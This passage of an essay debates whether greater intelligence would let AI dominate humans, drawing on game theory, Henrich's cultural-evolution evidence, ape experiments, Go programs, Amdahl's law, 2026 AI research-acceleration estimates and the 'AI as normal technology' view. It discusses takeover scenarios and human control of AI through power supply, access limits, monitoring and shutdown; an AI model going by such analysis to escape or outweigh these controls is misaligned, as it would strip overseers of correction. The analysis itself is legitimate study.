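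Another commenter doubted that the smarter side would reliably win. Many real conflicts can hurt both sides, whereas in chess and Go, which debates about AI often use as models, one player's gain is the other's loss. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price modeled such conflicts in 1973 with the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose two animals compete for food worth 2 points, and the loser of a fight loses 10 points. Hawks always fight and doves always back down. Two hawks who meet get an average of −4 each, a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets 0, and two doves get an average of 1 each. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk can expect 2 − 6p points and a dove 1 − p. These are equal when p is 0.2, so the population settles at one hawk to every four doves rather than becoming all hawks.

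In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will beat a rational opponent, and doing that takes no great intelligence. But this works only if the weaker side can do real harm to the stronger. Chimpanzees can't threaten humanity, so nobody negotiates with them. People would have plenty of leverage over an AI for as long as it ran on electricity they controlled, and much less if it could ever operate without them.

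### Whether brains or culture made humans powerful

A more damaging objection is that humans did not get their power from intelligence. If so, the counterexample and the prediction both fail. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which one of the people answering gjm summarized. He says that what separates us from chimpanzees is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of raw mental ability. They have better working memory in certain tasks, and they come closer to the best strategy in games where that strategy is to be unpredictable.

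Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 the members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia ate a fern called nardoo, as their Aboriginal neighbors did, but without preparing it properly, and wasted away. Groups can also lose what they know without any change in their brains. After an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Inuit in the far northwest of Greenland, the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks. They went without kayaks for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them.

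A simple model shows why reliable copying might matter more than cleverness. Suppose that each generation invents a new techniques and forgets a fraction f of what it inherited. The stock of techniques stops growing when losses equal gains, which happens at

stock = a / f.

A species that invents one technique per generation and forgets half of its stock will never have more than two. If it forgets only 1 percent, it can reach 100 without being any more inventive. Doubling its inventiveness while it still forgets half would only raise the limit from two to four. The model also fits the lost kayaks, because a small group has fewer inventors and is more likely to lose the only people who know a skill.

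The dates also seem to support Henrich. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Another of gjm's readers quoted a passage from *Better without AI* in which David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He adds that the huge gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from any increase in innate intelligence.

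Chapman is right about the industrial revolution but goes too far about prehistory. Long before farming began, people had crossed open sea to Australia and settled in the Arctic, while chimpanzees never left the African tropics. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, though researchers still dispute how much hunting and climate each contributed. The late start of farming may also have had little to do with intelligence. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the climate had delayed it, an environmental bottleneck of the kind Chollet describes.

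### Children and apes compared

Experiments can separate the effects of brains from those of culture better than dates can. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities or choosing a tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and the orangutans 59 percent. On social tests, such as following someone's gaze or learning from a demonstration how to open a tube, the children got about 74 percent right and both kinds of ape around 35 percent.

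If humans had more of one general ability, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test. The result fits Henrich's view that we are specialists in learning from each other. The comparison has two weaknesses. The experimenter was human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the intentions of another species. And children of that age have most of their mental growth ahead of them, so a tie with chimpanzees on physical problems does not show that adults would tie too.

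Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build on their members' discoveries. They used a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two members reached it, and in much less time. The children taught and imitated each other and shared their rewards, and those who got more of this help did better.

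Chimpanzees might still do as well as humans if they grew up among people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her with their baby son Donald for nine months. Gua learned to obey many spoken instructions but never said a word, whereas Donald began to copy her calls for food. One pair of infants is weak evidence, but later attempts to raise apes in human homes did not produce a talking ape either.

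So brains are still part of Henrich's explanation. Chimpanzees lack the mental abilities to build up a culture like ours or fully take part in one. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems and learn new tasks, then it includes learning from other people, and the children were far better at that. Yudkowsky's counterexample holds in a weaker form, because a difference between brains did lead to an enormous difference in power, but it took culture and a very long time. Chollet, who said that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", could accept all of this.

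Brain size gives Yudkowsky some further support. Large brains use a lot of food and make birth dangerous, so natural selection should stop enlarging them once the drawbacks of a further increase match the benefits. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years, and Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of extra brain was increasing over that time. Shrinking drawbacks could explain some of the growth, since cooked food is easier to digest and lets an animal manage with a smaller gut. But on Henrich's account the benefit would have increased too, because the more there is to learn from others, the more a good learner gains. This is awkward for Chollet, because if a richer culture makes a better brain more valuable, then a better brain should be able to achieve the most in the modern world, with its libraries and laboratories.

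### What copying would add

AI systems would not need to spend 200,000 years building a culture, because they start with ours. Language models already train on far more text than anyone could read. One of gjm's readers pointed out that training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in reply to Chollet's argument that science advances only at a steady pace and that researchers need ever more training as knowledge grows. He answered that every newborn human has to start from scratch because nobody can paste knowledge into a brain.

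gjm agreed that AI would probably be much better at accumulating knowledge than people are, but wondered how much difference that would make. The great change may have been between hardly accumulating it at all, like chimpanzees, and doing it properly, like us. The model above gives some support to this doubt. Going from losing half of all techniques to losing 1 percent multiplied the stock by 50. Since people invented writing and printing they have lost little of importance, so an AI with perfect recall would have less left to gain. One commenter concluded that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and that an AI could only do it faster.

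Greater speed might be enough. Another participant imagined waking up for one day each month while everyone else lived normally, and expected to be overwhelmed within a few of those days. To someone living that way, the world would seem to run 30 times faster. If AIs could build on each other's work at that rate, they would match the progress humans made between 1517 and 2017 in about 17 years. They could not do this in fields that depend on slow experiments, and once they had learned what is in human books, they would have to discover new things themselves.

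These replies support the prediction that AI could come to dominate people, but largely by replacing the claim about intelligence. A million copies of a system no smarter than a good engineer, all learning from each other's work, might have more power than a single mind far beyond Einstein's. Neither copying nor speed is a form of intelligence as defined here. Some intelligence is still necessary, because ants cooperate in vast numbers and have not built a civilization. Above that minimum, human history is better evidence for the power of many minds sharing knowledge than for the power of one brilliant mind. These grounds for worrying about AI would therefore apply before it reaches superintelligence.

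### Whether there is much room above us

Chollet has a newer reason to think that the step above us is smaller than the step from chimpanzees to us. In a March 2026 Twitter post, which Towell quotes, he compares intelligence to a ball that is already nearly round. He argues against the idea that a future AI could have an IQ of 10,000, on the grounds that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. For example, if the bound were 100 and chimpanzees scored 10 and humans 80, humans would be eight times as good as chimpanzees, but no machine could be more than 1.25 times as good as humans.

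Nobody has measured how close humans are to the bound, so any scale is made up. Towell takes the theoretical best to be Solomonoff induction, which no real machine could run. Yudkowsky asked in 2017 why we should think humans are at the upper limit of being good at science any more than chimpanzees were. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to think they are not. In evolutionary terms, humans built a technological civilization almost as soon as they were able to. Their intelligence is therefore likely to be close to the minimum such a civilization requires, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also close to the maximum possible.

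Even if Chollet is right about the bound, small gains near it can have large effects. Somebody who gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is about 90 percent. Chollet would call the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent marginal, but over 1,000 steps it raises the chance of finishing without a mistake from about 1 in 23,000 to about 37 percent.

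A player does not have to be much better than an opponent to win nearly every time. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2025) distinguishes a superintelligence whose abilities have a limit from one that could grow beyond all understanding. He compares the limited kind to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, whose games people can mostly follow. Chess has an upper bound, since nobody can play better than perfectly. Yet the best human players have no realistic chance in a match against the best programs, even when they can follow the moves.

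A single ratio may not capture everything that matters about intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that minds can be ranked along a single line. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman abilities in others. This counts against both Chollet's ball analogy and the ladder from chimpanzee to human to superintelligence that the analogy with human dominance relies on. Chimpanzees beat humans at a few memory tasks, but this hasn't helped them, so what matters is which abilities a mind has and what they let it do.

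Mathematics is one area where machines have gone well past us. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes OpenAI's announcement that its models had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. Three years earlier, the company reported that its models were good at grade-school math. Chollet could reply that the models learned from vastly more mathematics than any person sees, so their conversion ratio may still be worse than ours. That reply would preserve his claim about the bound but make it matter less, because a system with a poor ratio would still have solved a problem that the best human mathematicians could not.

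## Evidence from AI systems and the pace of research

AI systems are a more direct test than chimpanzees or conscripts, because engineers have already built machines that outdo people at particular tasks. We can ask how far each machine went beyond what civilization had achieved, and what it could then do.

### What the games show

Yudkowsky's favorite example in 2017 was Go. Human masters learn from a huge stock of recorded games and from teachers who learned from the same games. Yudkowsky pointed out in his MIRI reply that not even von Neumann could have reinvented all this knowledge alone and gone on to beat the best players. DeepMind's original AlphaGo started from a database of human games. AlphaGo Zero followed less than two years later with a simpler design, and it needed only three days of self-play to surpass all human players.

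Chollet argued that only civilization as a whole could create superhuman AI, and that such an AI would be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky thought this argument needed the general premise that once civilization has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. AlphaGo Zero and the chess computer Deep Blue are counterexamples, as is Kasparov, who beat thousands of online players who had a day to vote on each move. Anyone who thinks civilization will stay ahead of every individual system on some other problem now needs a reason specific to that problem.

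AlphaGo Zero's success is limited evidence about other fields because Go has complete rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can simulate it perfectly. DeepMind reported that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years. The program could practice this much because each game took little computing time, whereas no chemist can try 4.9 million drugs on patients. Kasparov's victory has a similar limitation. He beat a crowd that voted on its moves, which is a poor way to organize people for chess, but he could not have beaten thousands of engineers at building an airliner.

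Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and broader problems. He noted that human civilization also taught itself by a sort of self-play, since it did not learn from aliens. But civilization had to learn in the real world, where a farmer who tries a new crop waits months for the result. The games measure intelligence in a narrow area, and winning them gave the machines no power; DeepMind decided what AlphaGo Zero would play and when it would stop.

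### Whether progress is linear

Chollet expected self-improving systems in the real world to run into bottlenecks because, when one part improves, other parts hold it back, communication gets harder and opposing forces appear. He concluded that such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement", meaning they improve at a steady rate or along an S-shaped curve that levels off. His main example was science. He thought that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920, and that medicine had been improving at a steady rate for decades.

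Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world GDP was enough to refute this. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years, and linear growth can't sustain that for long. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to find inside a single unified agent.

World GDP has grown exponentially, which refutes the claim that no real system can. It is weaker evidence about research, because an economy can also grow by adding workers and factories. The number of scientists rose many times over during the twentieth century. If science still advanced at a steady rate, the average scientist was achieving less and less, as we would expect if Chollet were right about bottlenecks.

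Boaz Barak thought that science was accelerating. He gave the examples of computer simulations, which help physicists, and quantum physics, which helps engineers build better computers. To show how little influence intelligence alone may bring, he cited William James Sidis, a child prodigy who ended up in obscurity. Barak expected the acceleration to continue through better tools rather than simulated geniuses. His position combines Yudkowsky's feedback loop with Chollet's view that the loop runs through civilization. None of the three had a good measure of scientific progress, so they could not settle whether progress was linear.

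### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that a share p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up AI progress 50 times. With s = 1,000, the formula gives a speedup of about 48 if p, the share of the work that is thinking, is 0.98. The speedup is about 10 if p is 0.9 and about 2 if p is 0.5. If p is 0.5, even infinitely fast thinking could not more than double the pace. The dispute is therefore largely about p. Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", which implies that p is small. Yudkowsky's guess requires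 thinking to be about 98 percent of the work.

Yudkowsky also guessed that processors 1,000 times faster would speed up research by at most a factor of 5. If the true factor were near 5, the formula would imply that computing is about 80 percent of the work, so thinking could not also be 98 percent of it. The two guesses would then be consistent only if one input could partly replace the other, which the formula leaves out. For example, researchers with more time to think might learn as much from smaller experiments, and Yudkowsky did expect them to run smaller ones.

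Economists have models that allow for this. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research could grow roughly as

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

In this model, thinking 1,000 times faster speeds up research about 45 times, which is again close to Yudkowsky's guess. But nobody has observed a speed-up close to 1,000-fold, and an exponent that fits small changes may not hold for huge ones.

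### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has few of the bottlenecks that Chollet describes, because a proof doesn't require a laboratory or anyone's permission. It is therefore a fairly clean test of his prediction that a superhuman brain, like people with very high IQs, would not "solve major outstanding problems".

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Only 78 were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis,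 arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved. There were 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. That is a rate of 64 a year, against an earlier average of less than one. Whatever was true in 2017, mathematics is now advancing much faster than it did in 1920.

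Chollet could answer that this is externalized intelligence, since the models learned from centuries of human mathematics. Mathematicians' reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) partly support him. Roman Sauer recognized in the model's solutions to two very different problems a favorite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He was still stunned. He and his colleagues had access to the same literature, and the problems had remained open. So the literature was necessary, but it does not explain why the model solved problems that its human readers had not.

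These results measure intelligence rather than power. People chose the problems, owned the computers and decided what to publish, and a proof gives nobody power until somebody finds a use for it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. One of them is a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, and he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He also thinks people who harp on this misunderstand mathematics, which eventually leads to advances in science and technology. If he is right, the results may bring power later, mainly to whoever can turn them into technology.

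### The speed of AI research

AI research is closer to Chollet's original subject. It has real bottlenecks, because experiments need scarce computer chips and take time to run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at AI research so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

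The estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

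If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. That speed-up does not yet decide between Chollet and Yudkowsky, because both views allow it and differ on what comes next. Under Amdahl's law, if thinking makes up 98 percent of the work (p = 0.98), AI would only have to make the thinking 1.8 times faster to produce that result. If p is 0.5, AI would have to make its half of the work 9 times faster, and further improvement could never raise the total speed-up above 2. A lasting speed-up of 3 would therefore rule out a p of 0.5. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

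In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and AI can do that without changing the overall pace much. A faster release schedule is also a poor measure of progress, and impressions of speed can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial that Kwa describes, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which rests on benchmark results, therefore deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark.

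### From code to research output

Kwa estimated how much more research a person can do when AI writes the code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI did not help with the other half. If that other half were a strict bottleneck, researchers could use at most twice as much code as before. Since they produced 8 times as much, Kwa inferred that code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

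The inference depends on the extra code being valuable. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and people may use it to build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If 8 times as many lines were equivalent to only 4.4 times as much code, Kwa's estimate would fall to around 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree. These figures are for researchers' own output. If computing power stays the same, a gain of 2.8 in Greenblatt's formula produces a gain of only 1.77 for research as a whole.

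Computing power, the other input in that formula, is growing too. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which would make research about 1.6 times faster each year even if researchers got no more productive. If computing power grew 8 times in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about 5 times faster. More of that gain would come from the added chips, which somebody has to build and pay for, than from the researchers' higher productivity.

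These figures all measure productivity in companies that supplied the goals, the computers and the staff, so any power that results belongs first to those companies. The figures also describe AI added to existing teams, which makes them weaker evidence about systems that could also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

### The case for AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for separating capability from power in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. The last step can take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganized the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar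 reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

They also argue that people should worry about power, and that human power has grown through technology while our brains have hardly changed. In their view, AI is part of that technology, and people can keep control of it by limiting what it can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They doubt that human limitations are serious enough in many real-world tasks for AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess. For example, they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

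AI has since proved able to far outperform people at mathematics. Their argument about slow adoption is stronger, but it applies to the economy as a whole. An AI developer can use its own models as soon as they are ready, without waiting for hospitals or courts to change their procedures. If METR is right about Anthropic, at least one company has already benefited considerably from doing so. Slow adoption elsewhere would then widen the gap between the fastest users and everyone else.

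Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control differs from Chollet's, although both lead to less worry about superintelligence. Chollet held that a much smarter mind would not gain matching power because its environment would limit it, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can arrange the environment to limit it. Their argument leaves open how much an AI could do with the money, computers and permissions that its owners might give it. Businesses have a strong reason to be generous with these, because an agent that has to ask before every step saves them less work.
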